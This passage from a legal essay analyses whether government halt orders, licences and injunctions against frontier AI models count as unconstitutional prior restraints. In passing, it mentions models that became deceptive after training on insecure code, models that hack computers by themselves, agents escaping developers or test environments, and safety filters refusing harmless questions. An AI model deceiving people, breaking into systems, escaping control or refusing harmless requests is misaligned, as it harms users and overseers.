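*FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), on licences for adult businesses, falls between the park and film cases. Justice O'Connor, writing for three justices, would have required a quick decision and prompt access to court, but would not have required the city to go to court and carry the burden of proof. She reasoned that a business whose existence depends on a licence has every incentive to fight for it, unlike an exhibitor with a stake in one film. That reasoning would fit OpenAI or Anthropic better than a university team with one set of weights and no litigation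 budget.

A model licence would look like the park permit if the law applied to any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and officials checked only that the developer had secured its servers. If officials instead read the model's answers about pathogens and decided whether they were acceptable, the licence would look like Maryland's film board.

### The June 2026 letter under Freedman

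If *Freedman* applied to the June letter, the letter would fail every part of it.

*Freedman* requires assurance in advance, from a statute or an authoritative court ruling, that a restraint will last only for a brief, fixed period. Lutnick set no end date for the order, and the regulations gave the government up to 90 days to decide a licence application or refer it to the President, much as they did in *Bernstein*. The order lasted 18 days, far less than the 50 days that were too long in *Teitel*, but Anthropic could not have known that on 12 June.

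Neither the letter nor the export statute provided for prompt judicial review, and Congress had exempted these decisions from ordinary review. Legion LegalTech sued eleven days after the order, and the court had not ruled when Commerce lifted the order.

*The burden on the government.* Lutnick did not go to court. Anthropic had to apply for a licence or persuade officials privately that its safeguards worked.

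The government would reply that *Freedman* does not apply because Lutnick was regulating exports, regardless of what the models output. Even if a judge agreed, *Thomas* would still require clear standards and effective review. The regulation Lutnick cited does contain a standard, an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use, but that phrase probably would not guide a judge much when Lutnick applied it to every foreigner in the world. On review, the government's best answer is that courts can still hear constitutional claims despite the exemption, though the statute does not guarantee a quick ruling.

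He could also point out that the letter barred only foreign nationals and that Anthropic chose to cut off Americans. Under *Near*, courts look at an order's effect, which helps the company. If shutting down was the only way to comply in 90 minutes, a judge could fairly treat the shutdown as the order's effect.

### A licensing statute that could pass

Congress could write a scheme with all three safeguards. One version would work like this:

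1. The statute covers models above a published threshold of training compute or measured capability, so a developer knows beforehand whether it needs a licence.
2. It lists the only grounds for refusal in specific terms, for example that the model gives substantially more help with a biological weapon than public sources do. Officials must give written reasons.
3. A developer may submit a finished model before announcing a release date. Brennan suggested the same for films, so that cinemas could advertise safely.
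4. The agency has 21 days to grant the licence or sue. If it does neither, the developer may release the model.
5. In court the agency carries the burden of proof. The model stays unreleased for at most another 14 days while a judge hears the evidence, partly in closed session if necessary, and an appeals court must take the case at once.
6. If a model is already in public use, the agency must get a court order before anyone has to switch it off, except for a very short emergency stop that expires by itself.

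The day counts are illustrative, since *Freedman* set no rigid limits. Brennan suggested as a drafting model a New York procedure for obscene books, which required a hearing within a day of the parties' filing their positions and a decision two days after the hearing ended. No judge could assess a frontier model that fast. Three weeks for testing is more realistic, because Commerce's AI testing centre examined both the old and new safeguards on Fable 5 in less than that.

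Some people who favour restrictions on frontier models want formal rules for practical reasons. Before the June order, the White House refused to let Anthropic give more companies access to Mythos. The blogger thezvi argued at the time, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, that reviewing only the most powerful models, under procedures officials could not easily abuse, could be good policy. But improvised vetoes, thezvi argued, reward companies with connections and make planning impossible. This criticism is close to the Court's objection to the Lakewood mayor's unchecked discretion.

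### Mark and Scher's "administrative" prior restraint

Mark and Scher expect a scheme of this kind to survive. They separate "classic" prior restraints, such as a ban on publishing AI research, from "administrative" ones, such as a requirement to get approval before releasing weights or opening hosted access. In their view, a classic restraint needs proof of direct, immediate and irreparable damage, while an administrative one needs clear standards, a prompt decision, judicial review and a burden on the government to justify refusal, unless it is content-neutral, in which case it needs none of these safeguards. They think safety tests could count as content-neutral because they look for dangerous conduct, such as a model seeking power or deceiving its developers, and do not censor opinions.

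Mark and Scher raise two objections themselves. Models act mostly by producing text, so a test of conduct is often a test of what the model writes. Training a model to pass a test can also change its answers elsewhere. In one experiment they cite, researchers who trained models to write insecure code found that the models became malicious and deceptive on unrelated subjects. Compulsory safety training could similarly, and unintentionally, alter what a model says about politics. Mark and Scher hope that better understanding of models will reduce such effects, and they compare safety rules favourably with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1's refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square. They accept that a court might still find the tests content-based.

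A restraint does not get more lenient review just because it is administrative. *Alexander* defines prior restraints to include both administrative and judicial orders, and *Freedman* applied the "heavy presumption" of invalidity to any system of prior restraints. Justices Douglas and Black would have gone further in *Freedman* and banned film licensing altogether, however quick the procedure.

The safeguards Mark and Scher list also conflict with the approval schemes they take as models. They point to the regulators of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors, and say companies should have to demonstrate safety before they receive permission. *Freedman* instead puts the burden of proof on the censor. A drug company must wait until it has convinced the regulator, which can refuse approval without a court's agreement. A similar scheme for AI models could survive only as a content-neutral permit,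 or if the First Amendment did not cover the release at all.

Good procedures also don't give the government a reason to ban anything. Maryland could have stopped an obscene film because the First Amendment doesn't protect obscenity. But it does protect most technical information about hacking or biology, so an agency that met every deadline would still have to show why it could suppress that information in advance. Mark and Scher argue later in their paper that preventing catastrophic misuse could satisfy even strict scrutiny, but the label "administrative" doesn't help meet that standard.

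They also cite decisions upholding regulation of software. In several of these, someone had already distributed the software. In *United States v. Alavi* (2008), for instance, a court refused to dismiss an engineer's indictment for exporting nuclear simulation software. Such cases support punishing a dangerous release more than they support making every developer wait for permission.

### Recalling a model that people already use

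Under *Near*, an order recalling a model after its release could still be a prior restraint, since the judge's order in that case covered back issues as well as future ones. A government lawyer might argue that such a recall isn't "prior" because the model is already out, but this argument is particularly weak for hosted access. When officials recall a book, readers have already seen its words, but a hosted model writes each answer on request, so switching it off stops answers that nobody has seen.

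The argument is stronger for open weights, because the file is fixed and outsiders can already examine it. An order to take it down would still forbid future copies. The government's nearest analogy is *Alexander*, where officials destroyed stock already on sale, but only after a criminal trial. Commerce acted against Fable 5 before any court had found that Anthropic had done anything wrong. In *Fort Wayne Books v. Indiana* (1989), the Supreme Court refused to let officials seize a bookshop's entire stock on suspicion, before a hearing on whether it was obscene.

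*Freedman*'s rule about the status quo also works differently after release. Preserving the status quo means keeping unreleased weights on a lab's servers until a judge rules, but it would ordinarily mean leaving a service on if people already use it.

### Closure for reasons unconnected with speech

The government can cite *Arcara* to argue that a halt order is not a prior restraint. In that case, New York closed an adult bookshop over prostitution, under a public health law that allowed closures of up to a year. New York's highest court ruled for the shop, saying that the state could have arrested the offenders instead. The Supreme Court reversed, 6–3, and did not require the state to use a narrower remedy. It also rejected the comparison with *Near*, because the owners could sell the same books at another address and the closure had nothing to do with the books.

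Under *Arcara*, First Amendment scrutiny applies only when expressive conduct led officials to act or when a law inevitably singles out people engaged in expression. Justice O'Connor added that the case would have been different if the city had used prostitution as a pretext for closing a shop whose books it disliked.

An agency could rely on *Arcara* if a model had broken into other companies' computers by itself, because hacking expresses nothing. The decision suggests the agency could close the whole service without first trying to disable only the hacking. The lab could reply that a rule written only for language models arguably singles out a medium of expression. It could add that customers of a banned model would have no other way to get its answers, whereas the bookshop in *Arcara* could reopen elsewhere with the same stock.

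Neither reply is certain to succeed, but both are much stronger if officials act because of the content of a model's output, as they largely did in June.

### Orders that last until a flaw is fixed

A halt order can still be a prior restraint if the government promises to lift it once the developer repairs the model. In *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), a judge had barred newspapers from reporting a murder suspect's confession until the court had chosen a jury. The Supreme Court struck down the ban even though it would have expired on its own. An order that ends only when officials are satisfied with a repair may be even harder to defend, because the officials control how long it lasts.

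Florida has asked for a halt order in its suit against OpenAI. It wants a temporary injunction against new models until additional safety measures are in place (Kveglis, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, 2026). It filed the request in the state's 10th Judicial Circuit (News Service of Florida, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*, 2026). In October, eight more states sued OpenAI. They want courts to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

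An order halting release until a model is aligned with human values might never end, because nobody can say with confidence when a model meets that condition. *Vance v. Universal Amusement* (1980) is therefore an unfavorable precedent for the states. Texas had let judges indefinitely bar a cinema from showing films they had not seen because the cinema had shown obscene films before, and the Supreme Court found this unconstitutional. An order that required OpenAI to fix one identified flaw and set a date for the judge to review the order would be more likely to survive a challenge.

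### Conditions on a model's answers

The government can also let a model run but limit what it answers. SpeechMap, a project that measures which subjects models refuse to discuss, says in *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* that this happened to Fable 5. It objects that Commerce reviewed the model's filters in private, without a published standard or any means of appeal, and that users cannot tell which refusals the government wanted. It compares the filters to England's former licensing of printing presses, which left people free to speak in the town square but controlled how they could reach a large audience.

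The comparison would be good if Commerce had made such filters a condition of a licence. An official who approves a model only if it refuses certain questions forbids those answers in advance. Maryland's board similarly approved some films only after cuts, and *Freedman* applied to those decisions too.

In Fable 5's case, it is hard to find an order requiring the new filters. SpeechMap calls them "de facto regulation" that Anthropic cannot loosen, but Commerce lifted its controls on 30 June, and the company's fear of another letter is not a legal duty. Whether such pressure amounts to coercion is a separate question. Anthropic had also installed its own filters before the government intervened, and journalists found that they blocked harmless questions, such as what mitochondria are. A private company can choose to be that cautious without involving the First Amendment. When a filter blocks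 a question, the app passes it to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, so the user often still gets some answer. SpeechMap also found that only a small fraction of responses had changed.

### The November 2026 suit

On 12 November four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court for the broadest injunction yet sought against AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI want to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Their lawyer, Matthew Platkin, defended New Jersey's law on 3D-printed gun files when he was the state's attorney general.

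The complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), it calls five practices unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively;
- building AI that is broadly as capable as people, or more so;
- releasing powerful models that could cause a catastrophe;
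- releasing models that break into other people's computers;
- releasing models that could escape from their developers.

The First Amendment still applies when the plaintiffs are private groups, as they are here, because a judge's injunction is an act of the state. In *Organization for a Better Austin v. Keefe* (1971), a real estate broker persuaded an Illinois court to ban leaflets accusing him of frightening white homeowners into selling. The Supreme Court threw out the ban as a prior restraint that he had not justified.

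The companies' obvious reply to the nuisance claim is *Near*, since Minnesota also called the *Saturday Press* a nuisance. *Near* is a better reply to some of the five allegations than to others. A company that trains a model inside its own data centre is not yet communicating with anyone, so an order against training does not clearly meet the definition in *Alexander*. The companies would say that a ban on making films is also a ban on showing them. They could cite *Minneapolis Star* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink.

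The allegations about hacking and escape describe conduct, so the plaintiffs could rely on *Arcara*. They could also cite *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), where the Court declined to treat an injunction against anti-abortion protesters as a prior restraint. The judge had issued the injunction because of the protesters' earlier unlawful conduct, and they could still express their message elsewhere.

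The allegation about catastrophic risk is more vulnerable to a prior restraint objection, because some of the risk comes from what a model may tell its users. The headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) refers to systems that "proliferate bioweapons and cyberattacks". If the plaintiffs mean that models explain how to make a pathogen, they are asking the judge to stop speech because of its content.

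The suit's greatest weakness is its breadth. The plaintiffs want to stop models that nobody has built because of what earlier models did, which is roughly what Texas did to cinemas in *Vance*. A judge who took their evidence seriously could issue a much narrower order, such as a ban on releasing agents that have broken out of a test environment until the developer shows that it can contain them. If the judge did grant a wider order, companies accused of violating it could generally argue in their defense that the injunction was unconstitutional. California's courts usually allow that defense, which the marchers in Birmingham were denied.

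Bot Mutiny reported that, as of 13 November, no defendant in the case had filed a response and no court had ruled. Florida's motion against OpenAI was also pending, so no judge had yet decided whether an order to stop building or releasing AI models is a prior restraint.

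## The tests that apply if the order is not a prior restraint, and the TikTok case

If a court decides that a halt order is not a prior restraint, the government must still justify the burden on speech. The court must choose between strict and intermediate scrutiny, and that choice often decides the case. Under strict scrutiny, the government has to show that no less restrictive measure would work, and it usually loses. Intermediate scrutiny gives it much more freedom in choosing a solution. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the government won in the U.S. Supreme Court under intermediate scrutiny, even though the law could shut down a service with 170 million American users. Government lawyers would probably cite that case first to defend an order to shut down a hosted model.

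### O'Brien and Reed

In March 1966 David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War. Congress had made it a crime the year before to destroy a draft card, and a jury convicted him. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). Chief Justice Warren assumed that burning the card was partly expression, but held that the government may regulate such conduct if its rule meets four conditions:

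1. The rule is within the government's constitutional power.
2. It furthers an important or substantial interest.
3. That interest is unrelated to suppressing free expression.
4. The rule restricts expression no more than is essential to further the interest.

Warren thought the draft-card law met all four requirements. Officials used the cards to check quickly that a man had registered, and the law applied equally to someone who destroyed a card in private. He refused to consider whether members of Congress had really wanted to punish protesters.

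If the government's interest arises from the message itself, the rule fails the third condition and a court applies a stricter test. The Court explained in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989) that the fourth condition does not require the government to choose the least restrictive method, as long as its interest would be served less well without the rule and the rule does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A lab might argue that an order without authority from Congress fails the first condition, but this would mostly repeat its argument about legal power, and courts rarely decide cases on that condition.

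The modern rule for content-based laws comes from *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015). Gilbert, Arizona, let people display "ideological" signs of up to 20 square feet indefinitely, but signs directing people to an event could cover only six square feet and had to come down within an hour of the event's end. A small church that met in borrowed buildings repeatedly broke the limits on event signs. Town officials had nothing against the church, but all nine justices ruled in its favour. Justice Thomas, writing for six of them, held that a rule is content-based if its text distinguishes between subjects, even if the government had an innocent reason for adopting it.

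A rule with neutral text is also content-based if the government cannot justify it without referring to what people say, or adopted it because it disagreed with a message. The Court softened *Reed* a little in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), when it refused to treat a billboard rule as content-based merely because an official had to read a sign to apply it. An agency could therefore read a model's answers during testing without automatically triggering strict scrutiny.

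### Why Corley and Junger lost the stricter test

The Second Circuit upheld an order against posting DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs. Eric Corley had argued that the ban was content-based, but Judge Newman disagreed. He compared it to a ban on selling skeleton keys that open jail cells, which would be content-neutral even if some of the keys had a slogan on them. The copyright statute restricted DeCSS because the program could make a computer unlock a film, regardless of what a programmer might learn from reading it.

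Newman therefore used the intermediate test. The government had a substantial interest in preventing unauthorized access to films, and Corley had not suggested a way to stop the program's instant worldwide distribution with less burden on its expressive side. Newman also explained that software deserves different treatment from a blueprint or a recipe because a person has to understand a recipe and decide to follow it, while code can make a computer act at once.

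Judge Martin had chosen the same test for encryption code in *Junger* a year earlier, because the government wanted to control what the programs do. To pass it, officials still had to show that the harms were real, not merely conjectural, and that their rules would directly and materially reduce them.

### Dangerous abilities that consist of writing text

Newman's comparison with a recipe suggests that a court might treat two dangerous abilities of the same model differently. If a model writes exploit code that breaks into a server as soon as the user runs it, the code is much like DeCSS, and the government could reasonably argue for intermediate scrutiny of an order aimed at it. If the model explains how to make a pathogen more contagious, the user has to understand the explanation and follow it in a laboratory. An order aimed at that explanation looks content-based, because the danger comes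 from what the reader learns.

The government would reply that it is regulating a capability, regardless of what opinions the model expresses. But under *Reed*, a law can be content-based even if it treats all opinions equally. A law against discussing viruses, for example, would be content-based even if it applied to every view about them.

One way to check whether an order is content-neutral is to ask whether the company can escape it by changing what it says. In the TikTok case, the justices thought the law was content-neutral partly because TikTok could not avoid it by showing different videos. A lab often can avoid an order based on its model's capabilities by training the model to refuse certain questions. Commerce let Fable 5 return after Anthropic built a filter that did roughly this, which suggests that officials objected to some of the model's answers. The check is less revealing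 if the lab could also satisfy officials in other ways, such as verifying its customers' identities or removing the model's ability to run programs.

Paradis would apply *O'Brien* to algorithms because, he says, courts have long treated instructions as expressive conduct. He notes that appeals courts have let the government punish people for distributing instructions on tax evasion, drug manufacture and contract killing. But some of the best-known rulings of this kind had a different basis. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit let relatives of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for hit men after the publisher conceded, for purposes of the appeal, that it intended to help murderers. A lab that has spent months training its model to refuse requests for that kind of help does not have that intent.

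Barthold (2026) takes the opposite view in *AI + 1A*, arguing that most current proposals to regulate what models tell people are content-based and would fail strict scrutiny. His main examples are bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice from chatbots. Those bans are easier to challenge than a rule about exploit code, because the government objects to the conversation itself and cannot point to anything the text makes a machine do.

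The government also has a newer argument, based on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). Texas required pornographic websites to check their visitors' ages. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny even though the law singled out sexual material, reasoning that children have no right to see it and that the burden on adults was incidental. An agency could argue that nobody has a right to working attack code, and that the loss of a model's other answers is incidental. But the Court relied on the states' long-standing power to keep such material from children, and there is no similar tradition of restricting information about software flaws. Adults in Texas could also still visit the websites after proving their age, whereas in Case B the agency orders a lab to switch off a hosted model, so nobody can use it.

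### TikTok v. Garland

TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, has operations in China, and Chinese law requires it to assist the government's intelligence work. In April 2024 Congress made it unlawful to distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States from 19 January 2025, unless ByteDance sold the American business. A sale qualified only if the President determined that it would end Chinese control, including any cooperation on the recommendation algorithm. The President could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. Congress named TikTok in the statute, but the ban could apply to another company's app only if the President found a significant threat to national security after a public notice and reporting process.

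TikTok and a group of its users sued. The D.C. Circuit assumed that strict scrutiny applied and upheld the law anyway. The Supreme Court heard argument on 10 January and ruled for the government a week later, without dissent.

The Court was not sure that the First Amendment applied, but assumed that it did. The law directly regulated who controlled a company, and TikTok could not name a case in which the Court had treated such a rule as a direct regulation of speech. But the government did not dispute that ByteDance could not sell the business within 270 days, so the law was in effect a ban, and it plainly burdened what users could say and watch. The Court admitted that it had no clear framework for laws that regulate something other than speech but heavily burden speakers. Justice Sotomayor wrote separately that the Court did not need to assume the First Amendment applied, because earlier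 cases left no doubt that it did.

The Court applied intermediate scrutiny to the TikTok law because Congress had acted to stop China from collecting Americans' data, a purpose unrelated to the content of anyone's videos. Singling out one company can be a disguised way of punishing its speech, but TikTok's ties to a foreign adversary gave Congress a separate reason to treat it differently.

TikTok did not seriously dispute how much data it collected, which included users' locations, private messages and typing patterns, and details about phone contacts who had never used the app. The government feared that China would use this data to track federal employees, blackmail people and spy on companies. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to do so because it had better ways to get such information. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that judges owe substantial deference to Congress's predictions.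 The government needed only a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, and China's record of gathering data on Americans supplied that evidence. The government did not have to prove that China had already taken TikTok's data.

TikTok also objected that Congress had not restricted other apps that collect as much data. The Court replied that the government need not solve a whole problem at once. It also rejected TikTok's proposed alternatives, such as disclosure rules and limits on data sharing, because the intermediate test gives the government latitude to choose its approach. The Court stressed that the ban was conditional and would end if ByteDance sold TikTok. Officials had spent 2021 and 2022 negotiating a security agreement with ByteDance before deciding it would not be enough.

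The government's second reason for the law was that China could secretly change what Americans saw on TikTok. That reason is much more closely tied to content, and the Court avoided it by finding that Congress would have passed the law because of the data concerns alone. Justice Gorsuch was glad that his colleagues had not endorsed it, writing that "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" He also had serious reservations about calling the law content-neutral, though he thought it would survive any test.

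The same problem would arise if an agency halted a model both because it hacked computers by itself and because it explained hacking to users. The Court did not decide which test applies to mixed cases. Its solution worked only because Congress's record let the justices separate the two motives.

The justices also tried to limit the ruling. They emphasized its "inherent narrowness", said that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry, and noted that they had had little time. They relied only on the public record and did not look at the classified evidence the government had filed. Three days after the ruling, President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law, and he kept extending the delay for a year, which weakened the case for hurrying. A lab could fairly cite this if officials told a judge that a model had to go offline immediately.

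### Humanitarian Law Project

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the government won even though its rule was content-based. A federal statute makes it a crime to give "material support", including training and expert advice, to groups the State Department lists as foreign terrorist organizations. American activists wanted to teach the PKK, a Kurdish militant group, how to use international law and petition the United Nations. The government argued that this teaching was conduct and asked the Court to apply *O'Brien*.

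Chief Justice Roberts refused to apply *O'Brien*, because whether the activists broke the law depended on what they said to the PKK. The law barred them from teaching it a specific skill but let them share general knowledge. He required a stronger justification than *O'Brien* does, though he did not call the test strict scrutiny. The Court still upheld the ban 6–3, deferring to findings by Congress and to a State Department official's sworn statement that even peaceful help frees a terrorist group's resources for violence and makes it look legitimate.

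A lab could use the first half of this reasoning against a halt order. An explanation of how to break into a network teaches a specific skill, so a ban on such explanations should be content-based even if officials call it a rule about capabilities. The government would rely on the result, and on Roberts's respect for the executive's judgment about security. Paradis concedes that some national security laws have survived strict scrutiny.

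But the ban restricted the activists less than an order would restrict a model's users. The activists could still write or say whatever they liked about the PKK, as long as they did not coordinate with it. Roberts expressly declined to say that Congress could ban independent speech or extend the ban to support for domestic groups. An order like the one in Case B would cut off a hospital's security engineer as well as any foreign spy.

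### What a halt order would lack

The government had several advantages in these two cases that it would probably not have in defending a halt order:

- An act of Congress. Both cases concerned statutes. President Trump had tried to restrict TikTok by himself in 2020, and courts blocked him for exceeding his emergency powers. Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic relied on a general export statute that does not mention AI models.
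- A legislative record. Congress studied TikTok for years and set out the evidence in a House report. Much of the deference in the TikTok case was to Congress's predictions. Roberts also deferred to executive officials, so an agency could get some deference by compiling its own public record, but a letter sent three days after a model's release leaves little time for that.
- Foreign control. The danger in both cases came from a foreign adversary or terrorist group on the other side of the relationship. Anthropic is an American company. The June letter concerned foreign users, but the government feared what the models would tell them, while in TikTok's case it feared what the app would learn about Americans.
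- An alternative to closure. ByteDance could sell TikTok, and the activists could speak independently. Anthropic could apply for licences, but it had no published standard to meet. An order under Case B would not even offer that.

A missing item would not automatically defeat an order. If a model could disable power stations, a judge would be very unlikely to require a House report before upholding the order. The list matters most if the evidence is disputed, because the government would then be asking for the same deference with much less support.

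### xAI's suit against Colorado

The Trump administration has joined an AI company's constitutional challenge to a state law. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required those who develop or use AI systems for decisions such as hiring and lending to take steps against discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI argued that the law compelled speech, discriminated by content and viewpoint, and burdened users' speech.

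The Justice Department (2026) moved to intervene on 24 April, but its announcement describes only an equal protection claim. The department objected that Colorado required companies to prevent unintentional disparities between groups while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) attributes the First Amendment argument to both the department and xAI.

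Three days later a judge paused the law, though not because he had found anything wrong with it. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted a joint request to stay enforcement, which Colorado had agreed to. He ordered two main things:

- Colorado's attorney general may not start enforcement, or even an investigation, over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's future request for a preliminary injunction. This also covers any replacement law passed in the same session, and the wording does not limit the protection to xAI.
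- xAI must make that request within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules under the law or its replacement. Other deadlines in the case are on hold until the court rules.

Chung gave ordinary case-management reasons, such as saving the parties the cost of litigation, and did not discuss the First Amendment. On 14 May, Colorado replaced the act with a narrower law on transparency and consumer rights, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* suggests that the change may make some or all of xAI's claims moot. xAI's 28 days had not begun by late October, because the rules were still in draft when Crenshaw (2026) asked for changes on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing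 the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*.

If the Justice Department adopted xAI's view that a state regulates speech when it makes a developer change a model's answers, it would struggle to argue in another case that switching off a model affects only a machine. The department's equal protection claim does not make that concession. A lab could still quote Brett Shumate, the head of the department's Civil Division, who condemned laws that "force AI models to produce false results or promote ideological bias". The quotation would embarrass the government but do little to bind it, since courts do not normally hold the government to a legal argument from another case, especially one that no judge has accepted. The government could also argue that Colorado interfered with what models express, while a halt order deals with what they can do. That argument would work for an agent that breaks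 into computers, but less well for a chatbot that explains how to do so.

xAI has brought a similar question to court in Minnesota, which banned AI tools that create realistic nude images of real people and set penalties of $500,000 per violation. The company says the ban is content-based. On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend it, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The state can fine companies while the case continues, as reported in MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026), and xAI has appealed. A lab that receives a sudden halt order would have a better excuse than xAI for asking at the last minute, but it could weaken its case if it negotiated for months before suing.

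### Case B under both tests

Suppose Congress has given the agency the power it needs in Case B. Government testers have used the hosted model to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in hospital networks, no other model can do this nearly as well, and users keep getting past the lab's filters.

Under intermediate scrutiny, the government would have a good chance of defending the order. Preventing attacks on hospitals is clearly an important interest, and the testers' results make the harm more than conjecture. But the order also stops people from using the model to translate letters and draft contracts, so the lab would propose keeping it on for those uses, or only for vetted customers. TikTok's proposed alternatives did not persuade the Court, but the Court noted that the government there had not ignored less restrictive measures already proven effective. Lutnick let approved organizations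 use Mythos 5 again after two weeks, which a lab could cite as evidence that vetting is practical. The agency should still win if it can show that vetting would take time and that the shutdown will last only until vetting is ready.

Strict scrutiny would be much harder for the government to satisfy. The interest is compelling, but the agency would have to prove that less restrictive alternatives would fail. In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down limits on the hours of sexually explicit cable channels because the government had not shown that blocking them at a household's request would be ineffective. The agency in Case B might justify a shutdown of a few days by showing that every filter had failed. It would struggle to justify an indefinite shutdown for all users unless it could also explain why vetting customers would not work.

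Suppose that the testers get the same results from several rival models, including one that anyone can download, and that the agency halts only this lab's model. The order would be hard to defend even under intermediate scrutiny. An attacker can switch to another model in minutes, so the shutdown may not reduce attacks in the direct and material way that Martin demanded in *Junger*. The government would cite the Court's remark in the TikTok case that the government need not address a whole problem at once. But TikTok had a special characteristic, Chinese control, that justified different treatment. If this lab's model has none, a court might follow *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the justices doubted California's stated reason for restricting violent video games because the state had not restricted other violent media. The order would almost certainly fail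 strict scrutiny.

Much would therefore depend on what counts as "the same" ability. A match on one exploit, like the one Anthropic reported for Claude Haiku 4.5, does not show that two models are equally dangerous. If the halted model finds in an hour what its rivals find in a month, or needs no expert to guide it, the government can still argue that switching it off would prevent attacks. The government would need test results comparing the models, and a judge is more likely to defer to those than to an official's statement that the model is dangerous.

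## National security as a reason to stop publication of technical information

The government needs stronger evidence to stop someone from publishing than it needed to defend the TikTok law. The main precedents concern the Pentagon Papers, a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, and files for 3D-printing guns. When the government has had to seek a court order against a publisher, it has either lost or won only a temporary order. It has been much more successful against people who had agreed to keep secrets, and under export rules that a publisher has to sue to challenge.

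### The Pentagon Papers

On 13 June 1971 the New York Times began publishing a classified study of American policy in Vietnam, now known as the Pentagon Papers. The government sued two days later. In *United States v. New York Times Company*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (1971) stopped publication for four days without giving a view on the merits. Judge Murray Gurfein reasoned that a short delay would hurt the newspaper far less than publication might hurt the government, if the government was right. After hearing the evidence he refused a longer ban, but appeals kept the Times from publishing more of the study until the end of the month.

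In *New York Times v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1971) ruled 6–3 for the Times and the Washington Post, which had also obtained the study. The ruling itself is only three paragraphs long. The justices repeated that the government carries a heavy burden when it asks for a prior restraint, and held that it had not met it. They did not explain what would have been enough. All six justices in the majority wrote opinions of their own, which differ on exactly that point:

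- Black and Douglas thought the First Amendment never lets the government stop newspapers from publishing. Douglas added that the study was all history, with nothing in it later than 1968.
- Brennan accepted one very narrow exception. The government must prove that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something comparable to endangering a troop ship at sea. He thought that even Gurfein's four-day order had been unlawful.
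- Stewart, joined by White, asked whether disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. He believed the government was right to want some of the documents kept secret, but he could not say that any of them met this test.
- White was confident that publication would do substantial damage. He still voted for the newspapers, at least while Congress had not authorized such injunctions, and warned that the government might be able to prosecute them afterwards.
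- Marshall set no standard of harm. Congress had refused in 1917 and 1957 to pass laws that would have forbidden this kind of publication, and he thought courts should not supply a power that Congress had withheld.

Lawyers usually treat Stewart's words as the test. Only White joined his opinion, but Black, Douglas and Brennan would have demanded at least as much. Five of the nine justices would therefore have required Stewart's showing when Congress had not authorized the ban. Only Black, Douglas and Brennan had clearly committed themselves to siding with the newspapers even if Congress had passed a narrow statute allowing such injunctions.

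Chief Justice Burger dissented, partly because the courts had moved so fast that no judge knew all the facts. Justice Harlan, also dissenting, would have checked little more than whether the subject concerned foreign relations and whether a department head had personally judged the disclosure too dangerous. Under his approach, a sworn statement from a cabinet secretary might be enough to stop a lab from publishing. Under the majority's rulings, the government must produce evidence that a judge can weigh.

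### The hydrogen-bomb article

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, asked the Department of Energy to check the technical details of an article by freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Officials replied that much of the article was secret and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, so the government went to court.

Morland had worked from public sources and interviews, without access to classified documents. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, whoever produced them, unless officials have declassified them. The Act forbids disclosing such data with reason to believe that this will injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and it authorizes injunctions. James Goodale pointed out in *Born Classified* (1979) that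 under this theory the government did not have to show that anyone had leaked the information or even classified it.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Robert Warren (1979) granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March against publication of an article about the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement" and that a country would still need scientists and a large industry. But he found that the article contained essential concepts that nobody had published together, and that it could save a medium-sized country years of work on designs that would fail. As an example, he cited French physicists in the 1930s who overlooked a simple point about chain reactions, a mistake no other physicist noticed for about a year.

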